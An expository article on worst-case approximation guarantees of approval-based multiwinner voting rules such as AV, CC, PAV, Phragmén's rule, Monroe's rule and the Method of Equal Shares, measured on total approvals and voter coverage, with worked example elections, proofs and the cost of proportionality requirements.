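# Worst-case approximation guarantees for approval voting rules, and why observed performance is usually better

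## Approval ballots, the rules that count them, and what a worst-case ratio says

On an approval ballot, a voter marks every candidate he or she finds acceptable and leaves the rest blank. The ballot doesn't record rankings or degrees of approval, so a favorite and a barely acceptable candidate get the same mark. Approval ballots can fill a single office, but much of the theory concerns elections with several winners. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) treats electing a parliament, shortlisting job applicants and choosing dishes for a banquet as elections of this kind. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, calls any such set of winners a committee and writes its size as k, so an election with one winner is the case k = 1. All the ballots from one election together form its approval profile.

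The candidate with the most approvals is the obvious winner of a single seat, but when there are several seats, choosing the most approved candidates can conflict with representing as many voters as possible. Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *Utilitarian Welfare and Representation Guarantees of Approval-Based Multiwinner Rules*, contrast judges at a sports competition with citizens voting on where to build hospitals. The judges are estimating how good each contestant is, so the right shortlist is the k contestants with the most support. The k most popular hospital sites, however, might all be in one crowded district, and most people would rather spread the hospitals out so that as many citizens as possible have one nearby.

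Each aim has a number attached. Write A_i for the set of candidates that voter i approves, and W for a committee. Then:

- total approvals of W = the sum, over all voters i, of |A_i ∩ W|
- coverage of W = the number of voters i for whom A_i ∩ W is not empty

Total approvals is also called utilitarian welfare, on the assumption that a voter with three approved members on the committee is three times as well off as a voter with one. Lackner and Skowron state this strong assumption openly. Coverage, or the representation score, is the number of voters with at least one approved member on the committee, so a voter's second approved member adds nothing.

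### The rules

Approval voting (AV) selects the k candidates with the most approvals. A committee's total approvals are the same whether we add them up by voter or by candidate, so this simple count always finds the committee with the highest total.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) selects the committee with the largest coverage. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele mentioned it in 1895, and Chamberlin and Courant introduced it in a more general setting in 1983. Thiele also proposed proportional approval voting (PAV), which selects the committee with the highest score. A voter who approves j members of a committee adds 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j to its score. Each additional approved member adds less, so a bloc of like-minded voters must be larger to earn each further seat.

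All three rules can be described by a list of weights for a voter's first, second and third approved member, and so on (Baychkov 2026, *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*). AV has the weights 1, 1, 1, ..., CC has 1, 0, 0, ..., and PAV has 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... With its weights, PAV allocates seats as the D'Hondt method does when every voter approves exactly the candidates of one party. D'Hondt is a standard way of dividing parliamentary seats among party lists.

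CC and PAV score whole committees, and the number of possible committees explodes as elections grow. Both rules are NP-hard: there is no known method that finds the winning committee in reasonable time on every large election, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Each has a cheaper sequential version. It starts with an empty committee, adds the candidate who raises the score most, and repeats until it has filled k seats, never going back on a choice. (Sequential AV is just AV, since one candidate's approvals do not depend on who else is in.)

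Two other rules often discussed are Phragmén's sequential rule, from the 1890s, and Monroe's rule, from 1995. Under Phragmén's rule, each winner adds one unit of load, which can be divided in any shares among the voters who approve that winner. The rule fills seats one at a time, each time electing the candidate who keeps the heaviest load on any single voter as small as possible. Monroe's rule divides the voters into k groups of as nearly equal size as possible and assigns each group one committee member as its representative. It chooses the committee and the grouping that together give the most voters a representative they approve. The book *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes the properties of many more rules.

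### One election, counted several ways

Lackner and Skowron illustrate the differences between the rules with a small election for three seats. Thirty voters approve c1, c2 and c3, twenty approve c4, c5 and c6, and five approve c7, c8 and c9.

AV elects c1, c2 and c3, with 30 approvals each. That makes 90 total approvals, the most any committee can get, but only 30 of the 55 voters approve anyone on the committee. CC elects one candidate from each bloc, say c1, c4 and c7. All 55 voters then approve a committee member, but total approvals drop to 30 + 20 + 5 = 55.

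For PAV it is enough to compare a few ways of dividing the three seats. Giving all three to the large bloc scores 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 55, and giving one to each bloc also scores 55. One seat for the large bloc and two for the middle one score 30 + 20 × 1.5 = 60. Two for the large bloc and one for the middle one score 30 × 1.5 + 20 = 65, which is the highest score. So PAV elects, for example, c1, c2 and c4, which receive 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 approvals and cover 50 voters, leaving the five voters in the smallest bloc without a representative.

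The other rules elect the same committee. Sequential PAV takes c1 first, for a gain of 30. A second seat for the large bloc would then add 15, while a first seat for the middle bloc would add 20, so c4 comes next. c2 takes the last seat with a gain of 15. Phragmén's rule fills the seats in the same order, because after c1 and c4, electing c2 gives the lowest maximum load, 2/30 for each voter in the large bloc. Monroe's rule assigns voters to winners in groups of 18, 18 and 19. With c1, c2 and c4, it can give 49 voters a representative they approve, compared with 42 if each bloc gets one winner.

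To compare these results across elections of different sizes, we divide the total approvals or coverage a rule achieves by the most that any committee of size k could achieve on the same ballots. The quotient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the rule's ratio for that measure on that profile.

| Rule | Total approvals | Ratio | Coverage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 90 | 1 | 30 | 0.55 |
| CC | 55 | 0.61 | 55 | 1 |
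| PAV | 80 | 0.89 | 50 | 0.91 |

PAV falls about 10% short of the optimum on both measures. AV and CC each reach the optimum on one measure but fall about 40% or more short on the other.

### From one profile to every profile

A ratio of 0.89 describes one set of ballots. To say something about the rule itself, Lackner and Skowron take the lowest ratio over all possible profiles and call it the rule's guarantee. For a rule R and committee size k, the guarantee on total approvals is

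guarantee(k) = inf over all profiles A of [ min over W in R(A, k) of approvals(A, W) ] / [ max over all W of size k of approvals(A, W) ]

and the guarantee on coverage has the same form with coverage in place of approvals. The minimum in the numerator deals with ties: if a rule returns several tied committees, the worst of them counts. Only k stays fixed. Whoever is looking for a bad profile may use any number of voters and any number of candidates and fill in the ballots at will.

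The formula uses an infimum rather than a minimum because there may be no single worst profile. For example, suppose x voters approve c1, c2 and c3, and three other voters each approve a different candidate whom nobody else approves. With three seats, CC elects one of the popular candidates and two of the others, for x + 2 approvals out of a possible 3x. The ratio is 0.40 when x = 10 and 0.334 when x = 1,000, and it approaches one third as x grows without reaching it. Lackner and Skowron proved that the ratio can never go below 1/k, so CC's guarantee on total approvals is exactly 1/k. AV's guarantee on coverage is also 1/k.

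Exact values like these are rare. Usually there is a proof that a rule never drops below one number and an example profile where it drops to a higher number, so the guarantee lies between the two. For example, PAV's guarantee on coverage is at least 1/2 and at most 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2), which for three seats means between 0.50 and 0.60. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Completing Priceable Committees*, use "guarantee" for any proved lower bound, whereas Lackner and Skowron define it as the true lowest value, which may be unknown. A better proof raises the known bound without changing the true lowest value.

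Two related measures invert the ratio, so that 1 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. One is the price of a requirement, such as justified representation, which Elkind and colleagues study. It requires that in every group of at least n/k voters who share an approved candidate, where n is the number of voters, at least one voter approves a committee member. In the 30/20/5 election n/k is about 18.3, so the bloc of twenty must get a seat, and AV's committee doesn't give it one. The best committee that meets the requirement has 80 approvals, compared with 90 for AV's, so the price on this profile is 90/80 = 1.125. For each k, the price is the largest such value over all profiles. Brill and Peters note that a price of P corresponds to a guarantee of 1/P.

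The price measures the best committee that meets the requirement, while the guarantee measures the worst committee that the rule may return. Elkind and colleagues used the best committee because on some profiles no group of n/k voters agrees on any candidate, so every committee satisfies justified representation, including one made up of candidates whom no voter approves. Measuring the worst committee would make the requirement look disastrous on these profiles, even though it excludes no committee there.

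The other inverted measure is distortion, which concerns strengths of preference that the ballots do not record. It is the best achievable total divided by the total the rule achieves, in the worst case over all preferences consistent with the ballots. A distortion of 3 means the rule may achieve as little as a third of the best total.

### An idea borrowed from algorithms

Computer scientists have long used worst-case ratios for problems they cannot solve exactly in reasonable time. They prove that a fast method always reaches some fraction of the optimum. Voting rules provide standard examples. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (Peters, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) reports that a fast algorithm can always reach about 0.79 of the best PAV score and about 0.63 of the best coverage, and that doing better in general is itself NP-hard.

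Lackner and Skowron explicitly use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. They compare PAV with the highest possible total approvals. PAV is hard to compute, but the optimum is easy, because AV finds it by counting each candidate's approvals. The shortfall therefore reflects the approvals given up for a rule that also gives seats to smaller blocs, not limited computing power. They see the ratio as a complement to the older way of judging voting rules, which lists desirable properties and checks whether a rule has each one. A ratio can also show that one rule has slightly more of a property than another.

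The approach came into voting theory through distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006 to measure how much total utility an election can lose because voters report rankings but not how strong their preferences are. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the fifteen years of work that followed. Caragiannis and Procaccia studied the same loss for software agents that vote because reporting a full utility function would take too much communication. Lackner and Skowron applied the method to approval ballots and committees, with AV and CC as benchmarks, first in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019, and then in a longer journal article in 2020. From the start they compared their worst-case results with ratios computed on real and simulated profiles. Elkind and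 colleagues remarked that the rules often did much better on these profiles than their guarantees suggest.

Because AV is easy to compute, anyone who holds the ballots of a finished election can find the actual ratio on total approvals with one AV count and one division, and does not need a guarantee. A guarantee is useful earlier, when a town or a learned society is choosing a rule for elections that have not been held yet.

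Lackner and Skowron proved that PAV's ratio on total approvals never falls below 1/(2 + √k), which is 0.27 for three seats. In November 2026 Baychkov raised the bound to 2/√k − 2/k, or 0.49 for three seats. The ratio in the 30/20/5 election is 0.89 whichever bound is used, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.89 existed only because the earlier bound was loose.

Some of the gap is real, though. Suppose three seats are to be filled, and 200 voters approve c1, c2 and c3, 101 others approve only c4, and another 101 approve only c5. Electing c1, c4 and c5 gives a PAV score of 402. Replacing c5 with c2 gives 300 + 101 = 401, so PAV elects c1, c4 and c5 by one point. Its committee receives 402 approvals, compared with 600 under AV, a ratio of 0.67. PAV's true guarantee for three seats is therefore between 0.49 and 0.67, well below 0.89.

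The 200/101/101 profile could occur, but it takes some care to build because the two small groups must each be just over half the size of the large one, and no two groups can approve the same candidate. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (2025), which proves bounds of this kind for elections with a budget, acknowledges that they are "unlikely to be representative of real-world scenarios". If that is right, the society that finds 0.89 has seen an ordinary result and should expect more like it. But it may instead have been lucky in how its members voted. Does a guarantee of 0.49, or the earlier one of 0.27, help the society tell which is true?

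## How much total approval a proportional committee can lose

How worrying a low guarantee is depends on the kind of election that produces it. Lackner and Skowron constructed an election in which every rule that gives groups seats in proportion to their size does poorly on total approvals. Suppose 100 voters are filling 100 seats. Ten of them approve the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 approves one candidate whom nobody else approves.

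With one seat per voter, a proportional committee consists of ten of the bloc's candidates and all 90 private candidates. It receives 190 approvals, ten from each of the ten bloc voters and one from each of the 90 lone voters. AV elects the bloc's 100 candidates, who receive ten approvals each, or 1,000 in total, so the proportional committee's ratio is 0.19. The ratio is the same in Lackner and Skowron's original example, which has x identical voters in place of each one here, because x cancels out.

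When the proportional committee replaces AV's, the bloc loses 900 approvals and the lone voters gain 90. Ten people go from 100 approved members each to ten, and 90 people go from none to one. The change looks very bad by total approvals, which counts a voter's hundredth approved member as much as the first. Someone who thinks the first matters more may be quite happy with the proportional committee, although it scores only 0.19 by this measure.

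A bloc of ten is the worst size for 100 seats. If the bloc has b of the k voters, the proportional committee gets b² + (k − b) approvals and AV gets b × k, so the ratio is

b/k + 1/b − 1/k

With 100 seats, the ratio is 0.24 for a bloc of five or twenty and 0.51 for a bloc of fifty. Less approval is lost when the bloc is very large, because it gets many seats anyway, or very small, because it has few approvals to lose. The ratio is lowest at b = √k. Lackner and Skowron round √k down to a whole number, ⌊√k⌋, which gives a general upper limit of 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k. That is 0.56 for nine seats, 0.19 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000. The rounding makes the limit weak for some small committees. For eight seats it is 0.875, although a bloc of three brings the ratio down to 14/24, or 0.58.

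For this limit, Lackner and Skowron assume only that the rule gives each party its exact proportional share of the seats when the voters split into parties with no candidates in common and all those shares are whole numbers. PAV, Phragmén's sequential rule and Monroe's rule all do this.

### A floor for PAV

The bad profile gives an upper bound on PAV's guarantee. For a lower bound, Lackner and Skowron use the fact that swapping one member of a committee with the highest PAV score can't raise that score.

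Let w_i be the number of members of PAV's committee that voter i approves, and let T be the committee's total approvals, the sum of all the w_i. Let n̄ be the number of voters PAV represents, meaning those with w_i ≥ 1. If AV would elect a different committee, let c be the most popular AV winner whom PAV left out, and let n_c be the number of voters who approve c.

Now put c in the place of some member d. Each supporter of c adds 1/(w_i + 1) to the score, and each supporter of d takes away 1/w_i. A voter who approves both really contributes no change, but counting a gain and a slightly larger loss only makes the swap look worse than it is. Therefore

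change in score ≥ (sum over supporters of c of 1/(w_i + 1)) − (sum over supporters of d of 1/w_i)

Do this for every one of the k members in turn and add up the results. The gains from c appear k times. On the other side, a voter with w_i approved members appears w_i times and loses 1/w_i each time, which comes to exactly 1. The losses therefore add up to n̄. PAV's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are what make this cancellation work. Since no swap raises the score, the whole sum is at most zero, and

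sum over supporters of c of 1/(w_i + 1) ≤ n̄/k

The next step is the inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means. For z positive numbers, the sum of their reciprocals is at least z² divided by their sum. Apply it to the n_c numbers w_i + 1, and write T_c for the sum of w_i over the supporters of c:

n_c²/(T_c + n_c) ≤ n̄/k

Let a = n_c/n̄, where n_c is the number of voters who approve c, the most popular AV winner that PAV leaves out, and n̄ is the number of voters PAV represents. Rearranging gives T_c/n_c ≥ ka − 1, so c's supporters approve at least ka − 1 committee members on average. If PAV fills 100 seats and c has half as many supporters as there are represented voters, those supporters approve at least 49 members on average.

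It remains to compare the totals. The AV winners who are also on PAV's committee have at most T approvals between them. There are at most k others, with at most n_c approvals each, so the optimum is at most T + k × n_c. Dividing by T gives 1 + k × n_c/T, and there are two ways to stop T from being too small. Every represented voter approves at least one member, so T ≥ n̄, and the optimum is at most 1 + ka times T. Alternatively, T is at least T_c, which we have just shown to be large when c is popular. That route gives at most 2 + 1/a. Both hold, so

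optimum / PAV's total ≤ min(2 + 1/a, 1 + ka)

As a grows, one expression increases and the other decreases. At a = 1/√k they equal 2 + √k and 1 + √k, and on either side of that point one of them is below its value there. PAV therefore gets at least 1/(2 + √k) of the maximum total approval for any set of ballots.

Lackner and Skowron state only this last figure, but the version with a in it is more useful to someone who knows roughly what the election will look like. For 100 seats it gives:

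| Support for the left-out candidate (a) | Optimum is at most | PAV's ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 times PAV's total | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 3 times | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 11 times | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 6 times | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 4 times | 0.25 |

If every left-out candidate has little support, swapping them in can't add much total approval. If one of them has a lot of support, PAV must already have given those supporters many seats. Only candidates with support near 1/√k fall between these two cases, and the bad profile uses exactly that level of support, with a = 0.10.

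The bounds are still cautious. In the 30/20/5 election, PAV's committee represents 50 voters and leaves out c3, who has 30 approvals, so a = 30/50 = 0.6 and the ratio must be at least 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The actual ratio is 0.89. On the bad profile, the bound allows a loss of up to a factor of 11, and the actual loss is a factor of 5.3.

About three quarters of that last discrepancy comes from a step that is easy to repair. The proof uses either the n̄ represented voters or the supporters of c to bound T, when it could use both. At least n̄ − n_c represented voters do not approve c, and each of them adds at least one approval on top of T_c. Combining the two counts gives

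optimum / PAV's total ≤ 1 + k/(ka + 1/a − 2)

which for k of at least 2 is never more than 1 + k/(2√k − 2). For 100 seats, the floor rises from 0.083 to 0.15. Baychkov's bound brings it to 0.18. Since the ceiling is 0.19, there is almost nothing left to find out about PAV's worst case at this size. No cleverer profile can do much more damage than ten like-minded voters and 90 loners.

### Other rules, other floors

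For most other rules, the lower and upper bounds are further apart. Lackner and Skowron proved the bounds in the table, except PAV's lower bound, which is Baychkov's. The last column shows the resulting range for 100 seats.

| Rule | Guarantee is at least | Guarantee is at most | For k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PAV | 2/√k − 2/k | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Sequential PAV | 1/(2√k) | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.05 to 0.19 |
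| Phragmén's sequential rule | 1/(5√k + 1) | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 1/(2 + √(2k)) | 3/(2⌊√k⌋) | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| p-geometric rule | W/(k ln p + W) | 2W/(k ln p) + 1/k | 0.04 to 0.10 (p = 2) |
| Monroe's rule | 1/k | 1/k | 0.01 |
| CC and sequential CC | 1/k | 1/k | 0.01 |

Sainte-Laguë approval voting works like PAV but uses the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, which favor small groups a little more. The p-geometric rule uses the weights 1/p, 1/p², 1/p³ and so on. In its row, W is the number that satisfies W × e^W = k ln p, and W grows more slowly than a logarithm.

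The wide ranges for sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule probably reflect the limits of the proofs more than the behavior of the rules. Both ceilings come from the bad profile, where the two rules do exactly as well as PAV. *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules* (2018), which measures how strongly rules protect groups, also ranks PAV first, then sequential PAV, then Phragmén's rule, and describes the loss for the sequential rules as moderate.

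The geometric rules do worse because of how they weight seats, not because of how their guarantees are proved. Suppose a bloc of 63 voters all approve the same 100 candidates, 100 other voters each approve one candidate nobody else approves, and there are 100 seats. Under the 2-geometric rule, each further seat for the bloc counts half as much as the one before, so the bloc's sixth seat adds more to the score than a candidate with a single approval, but its seventh adds less. The bloc, 39% of the voters, therefore gets six seats, and the committee receives 472 approvals out of a possible 6,300, a ratio of 0.075. PAV gives the same bloc 62 or 63 seats, for a ratio of about 0.63. The example also shows that the true guarantee for p = 2 is below the 0.10 in the table.

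Monroe's rule can lose most of the total approval, even though it is usually considered proportional, because it counts only one representative per voter. Suppose 10,000 voters in 100 groups of 100 elect a committee of 100. Each group has a local candidate whom all its members approve, and 99 members of each group also approve the same 100 national candidates. Monroe's rule elects the 100 local candidates, because any other committee leaves at least one voter without a representative they approve. The local candidates receive 10,000 approvals in total, compared with 990,000 for the national candidates. CC makes the same choice. PAV elects the national candidates and loses no total approval, since replacing one of them with a local candidate would add one point to the PAV score but subtract about 98.

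More computation doesn't help either. One version of Phragmén's rule chooses the whole committee at once to balance the loads. It is much harder to compute, and Lackner and Skowron proved that its guarantee is only 1/k.

Giving up proportionality allows a better guarantee. Lackner and Skowron describe a hybrid that fills 76% of the seats by CC and the rest by AV. For 100 seats, it always secures at least 0.23 of the maximum total approvals. For 81 seats or more, its guarantees on both total approvals and coverage beat those of every proportional rule. On the bad profile, it elects 25 bloc candidates and 75 private ones, for 325 approvals, but leaves 15 of the lone voters with no candidate they approve of. As committees grow, its guarantee on total approvals stays near 0.24, while the upper limit on what proportional rules can guarantee falls toward zero.

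### What justified representation costs

All of these figures are for particular rules. A town might instead require only justified representation (JR) and choose the committee with the most approvals among those that satisfy it. The price of JR measures how much total approval the town gives up by doing this.

The loss is just as large on the bad profile. There n/k is 1, so each lone voter is already a group large enough to need a representative. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) notes that JR alone therefore forces every private candidate onto the committee. Only ten seats remain for the bloc, so no JR committee has more than 190 approvals. The highest possible total is 1,000, which is 5.26 times as many, and in general this ratio can reach at least √k/2. The loss can be much larger when candidates differ in quality and welfare takes that quality into account.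 The same paper shows that one adaptation of JR with a quality threshold can limit a committee to close to 1/k of the maximum welfare.

Elkind and colleagues proved that the ordinary price is never much higher than √k/2. Their method builds a good committee in two stages:

1. Elect the candidate who covers the most voters not yet covered, and repeat, as long as each new member covers at least n/k of them.
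2. Fill any remaining seats with the most approved candidates left.

When stage 1 stops, no group of n/k uncovered voters approves a common candidate, so JR holds however the remaining seats are filled. Stage 1 needs at most k seats because each member it adds covers at least n/k previously uncovered voters.

The number of approvals depends on how many seats stage 2 gets. If it gets 2√k or more, the committee contains roughly the 2√k most popular candidates, who alone have at least 2/√k of the best possible total. If it gets only x√k, with x below 2, then stage 1 filled nearly all the seats, each with n/k new voters. The voters added after the first seat don't support the first candidate elected, who is the most popular, so no candidate has more than about xn/√k supporters. AV's total is therefore at most about n(1 + x√k). The committee has about n approvals from stage 1 and, in the worst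 case, another x²n from the popular candidates of stage 2. The ratio of AV's total to the committee's is then at most about (1 + x√k)/(1 + x²), which is largest near x = 1, where it is about (1 + √k)/2. The exact theorem is that for any β below 2, the worst-case ratio is at most (1 + √k)/β once k is large enough.

This method quickly finds a good JR committee, but not necessarily the best one. It is easy to find some JR committee, or the committee with the most approvals, but Elkind and colleagues proved that maximizing approvals subject to JR is NP-hard. Even approximating that maximum within a factor of k^(1/2 − ε) is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0.

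The proof turns a network problem into an election. Each point in the network becomes a voter, and each link becomes a candidate approved by the voters at its two ends. Another y voters, with y close to the square root of the number of points, all approve the same long list of extra candidates. The number of seats is half the number of voters, so n/k = 2, and JR protects every pair of voters who share a link. Every link in the network must therefore share a point with an elected link. A link earns only two approvals, while an extra candidate earns y, so the JR committee with the most total approval uses as few links as possible. Finding that smallest number is known to be hard, and so is estimating it well.

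The two-stage method always gets within a factor of about √k/2 of the optimum, and no fast method can do much better on every election. This limit is also a worst-case result, so a fast method may do better on a particular town's ballots.

### The best committee and the worst

The worst JR committee may be one that nobody approves. Extended justified representation (EJR) is a stronger condition, requiring that in every group of ℓ × n/k voters who share ℓ approved candidates, some voter approve at least ℓ members. PAV always satisfies EJR, so, as with JR, some EJR committee always gets at least 1/(2 + √k) of the best total. But Brill and Peters showed that the worst EJR committee can get far less.

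In a 100-seat version of the example, there are 100 popular candidates. Each voter approves exactly 50 of them, and every possible set of 50 is approved by the same number of voters. The voters are also divided into 25 equal districts, and everyone in a district approves its four local candidates. Electing the 100 popular candidates would give each voter 50 approved members, while electing the 100 local candidates would give each voter four, a ratio of 0.08.

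The local committee still satisfies EJR. EJR would require a fifth approved member only if at least 5% of the voters agreed on five candidates. About 2.8% approve any given five of the popular candidates, a district has just 4% of the voters, and even fewer voters agree on larger sets of candidates. Half the electorate approves each popular candidate, but EJR does not protect these voters because they disagree about the others. Including every such ballot takes more than 10^30 voters, although 10,000 voters choosing their 50 candidates at random would almost certainly work too. For large k, Brill and Peters can make the ratio nearly as low as 1/k.

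A slightly stronger requirement, EJR+, closes this loophole. Whenever ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same candidate, either that candidate must get a seat or some voter in the group must approve at least ℓ committee members. In the example, half the voters approve each popular candidate, so a committee of local candidates would satisfy EJR+ only if some voter in that half approved at least 50 members. Every voter approves four, so the committee fails.

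### Committees that voters could pay for

EJR+ is especially useful in combination with conditions based on voter budgets. Each voter gets a budget of k/n, enough in total to buy k seats at a price of 1 each, and may spend it only on candidates they approve. Brill and Peters call a committee affordable if the voters can pay for all its members in this way. A committee is priceable if, in addition, no unelected candidate's supporters have more than 1 left in total.

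The best-known rule of this kind is the Method of Equal Shares. It repeatedly buys the candidate whose supporters can share the cost with the smallest maximum payment per voter, and stops when no remaining candidate's supporters have enough money. In the 30/20/5 election, a candidate costs 1 and each voter starts with 3/55, so the blocs have 1.64, 1.09 and 0.27 in total. The two larger blocs buy one candidate each, and then no bloc can afford another.

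How a rule fills the empty seat affects the total a good deal. If AV fills it, the large bloc gets a second member and the committee has 80 approvals, as under PAV. If CC fills it, the seat goes to the bloc of five and the total is 55. Brill and Peters proved that, for k seats, Equal Shares completed by AV always secures at least 2/√k − 2/k of the best total, or 0.18 when k = 100.

The Greedy Justified Candidate Rule does slightly better. A candidate is eligible if, for some ℓ, at least ℓ × n/k of their supporters each approve fewer than ℓ of the members elected so far. The rule repeatedly elects the eligible candidate with the largest group of such supporters. When no eligible candidates remain, the committee satisfies EJR+, and AV fills the remaining seats.

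The proof is short. List AV's winners from most to least popular, and let c be the first one missing from the committee, with α × n/k supporters. If α is below 1, the committee has as many approvals as AV's. Otherwise c can be missing only because some supporter of c already approves about α members, all at least as popular as c. So about α of AV's top winners are on the committee, and by the definition of the rule every other member has at least n/k supporters. Counting approvals on both sides, with some care over rounding, shows that the ratio is at least

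α/k + 1/α − 1/k

This is the same expression as for the bad profile, with α in place of the bloc size b. So the ratio is always at least as high as on a bad profile whose bloc is the same size as the first missing candidate's support. The minimum over all α is 2/√k − 1/k, or 0.19 for 100 seats, and it equals the ceiling when √k is a whole number. Elkind and colleagues had left open whether any method could reach that ceiling.

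The result also gives the price of the stronger requirements for such k. With 100 seats, the price of JR is 5.26, and the price of EJR+ is the same because the rule satisfies EJR+. A town that already requires JR can therefore require EJR+ without increasing its worst-case loss of approvals.

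## How many voters a rule can leave unrepresented

AV always elects the committee with the most total approvals, but that committee can leave almost everyone without a representative. Suppose an election has ten seats and ten groups of voters, nine with 100 members and one with 101. Each group approves ten candidates of its own. The largest group's candidates get 101 approvals each and the others get 100, so AV gives all ten seats to the largest group's candidates. That committee represents 101 of the 1,001 voters, while a committee with one candidate from each group would represent all of them. With k seats and k such groups, one with x + 1 voters and the others with x, the ratio of voters AV represents to the most any committee could represent is (x + 1)/(kx + 1), which approaches 1/k as x grows.

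Approval voting (AV) always elects the candidate with the most supporters. If that candidate has m supporters, AV covers at least m voters. No committee of k can cover more than k × m voters, because no candidate has more than m supporters. AV therefore always covers at least 1/k as many voters as the best possible committee, and no higher guarantee holds.

### Why PAV always covers at least half

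PAV does much better, which Lackner and Skowron proved with the same kind of swap that gave the bound on total approvals. They pair each member of PAV's committee with a member of CC's, matching anyone on both committees with themselves. They then consider k separate swaps, each replacing one member of PAV's committee with their partner from CC's.

As before, the losses from all k swaps add up to at most n̄, the number of voters PAV represents. Each voter whom only CC's committee covers gains at least 1 over these swaps, because a voter's first approved member adds 1 to the PAV score. No swap can raise that score, so there are at most n̄ such voters. CC's committee therefore covers at most n̄ voters whom PAV also covers and at most n̄ whom it doesn't, so PAV covers at least half as many voters as the optimum.

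This leaves something out, since voters whom both committees cover also gain from the swaps. One who approves w members of PAV's committee loses 1 in total and gets back at least 1/(w + 1), a net loss of at most (k − 1)/k if w is below k. If w = k, the swap that brings in a CC member they approve costs them nothing, so the limit is the same. Counting these voters properly raises the bound to

PAV's coverage / best coverage ≥ k/(2k − 1)

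This matches the upper bound of 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) that Lackner and Skowron had already found, so PAV's coverage guarantee is exactly k/(2k − 1), which is 0.60 for three seats and 0.503 for 100.

The worst profile for 100 seats has 200 voters. Half of them form a bloc that approves the same 100 candidates, and each of the others approves one private candidate, whom nobody else approves. Giving the bloc its hundredth seat adds 100/100 = 1 to the PAV score, as much as electing a private candidate. PAV may therefore give the bloc all 100 seats and represent only 100 voters, although one bloc candidate and 99 private ones would represent 199.

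PAV, like D'Hondt, can give every seat to a bloc with half the votes, although the bloc hardly seems entitled to them all. This can happen when each remaining voter approves a different candidate and has only half a seat's worth of votes, because the rule can round all those halves down to zero. Sainte-Laguë approval voting has a better guarantee because it treats small groups more favorably.

| Rule | Coverage is at least | Guarantee is at most | For k = 100 |
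|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sainte-Laguë approval voting | 3/5 | 2/3 + 1/(9k − 6) | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| PAV | k/(2k − 1) | k/(2k − 1) | 0.50 |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.50 |
| Monroe's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/(k − 1) | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Sequential PAV | 1/(ln k + 2) | 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| AV | 1/k | 1/k | 0.01 |

(Sequential CC always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.)

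For Phragmén's rule, Lackner and Skowron showed that after i seats the committee covers at least i/(k + i) of the best possible coverage for k seats. With 100 seats, that is a third after 50 seats and a half at the end. Sequential PAV is the only rule here whose guarantee is still really uncertain. The proof compares the score the whole committee can collect from the voters it covers with the gain that an unelected CC candidate would have offered at each step, and this comparison loses a factor that grows with ln k. No known profile brings coverage down to that bound.

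Monroe's rule was designed to maximize representation, but it can still leave many voters unrepresented because it counts each member as representing only n/k voters. Suppose there are 200 equal groups and 100 seats. Each group has its own candidate, and the first 100 groups also approve one popular candidate. Monroe's rule counts that candidate as representing two groups. At least one of the other 99 seats must go to a group outside the first 100, but the score is the same whether the remaining 98 go to more such groups or to groups the popular candidate already covers. In the worst case, the committee represents 101 groups when it could have represented 199.

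### What proportionality costs in coverage

Part of PAV's shortfall comes from proportionality itself, and part from which proportional committee PAV chooses. The price of a proportionality requirement measures only the first part, because it compares the most voters any committee can represent with the most that a committee meeting the requirement can represent.

For JR, the price in coverage is 1, so a town gives up no coverage by requiring it. Elkind and colleagues get this from the fact that CC's committees always satisfy JR. If CC left out a group of n/k voters with a common candidate, its k members would cover fewer than n voters in total, so at least one member would be the only representative of fewer than n/k voters. Replacing that member with the group's candidate would increase coverage, which is impossible because CC already maximizes coverage.

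Requiring EJR can reduce the number of voters represented. In the 200-voter profile, the bloc has 50 times n/k voters and 100 common candidates, so EJR requires some bloc voter to approve at least 50 committee members. All bloc voters approve the same candidates, so the bloc needs at least 50 seats. The other 50 seats can cover at most 50 lone voters, so the committee covers at most 150 voters, compared with 199 without EJR. The ratio 199/150 is about 1.33, and the same construction with k seats gives 4/3 − 2/(3k).

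Elkind and colleagues proved that the price is never above 4/3. For ℓ = k, then k − 1, and so on down to 1, their method looks for the largest remaining group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates, elects those candidates and sets the group aside. When no more groups qualify, it fills the remaining seats to cover as many voters as possible. The finished committee satisfies EJR because any group it failed would still have been there for the method to find.

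Let a be the fraction of seats filled in the first part. Each of those seats came with at least n/k newly covered voters, so they cover at least a fraction a of the electorate. The remaining seats, a fraction 1 − a, can go to the most useful members of CC's committee, who cover at least a fraction 1 − a of the voters whom CC covers and the first part missed. Altogether, coverage is at least

a + (1 − a)²

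times the optimum. This is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the seats cover half the voters, and the other half cover half of those who are left.

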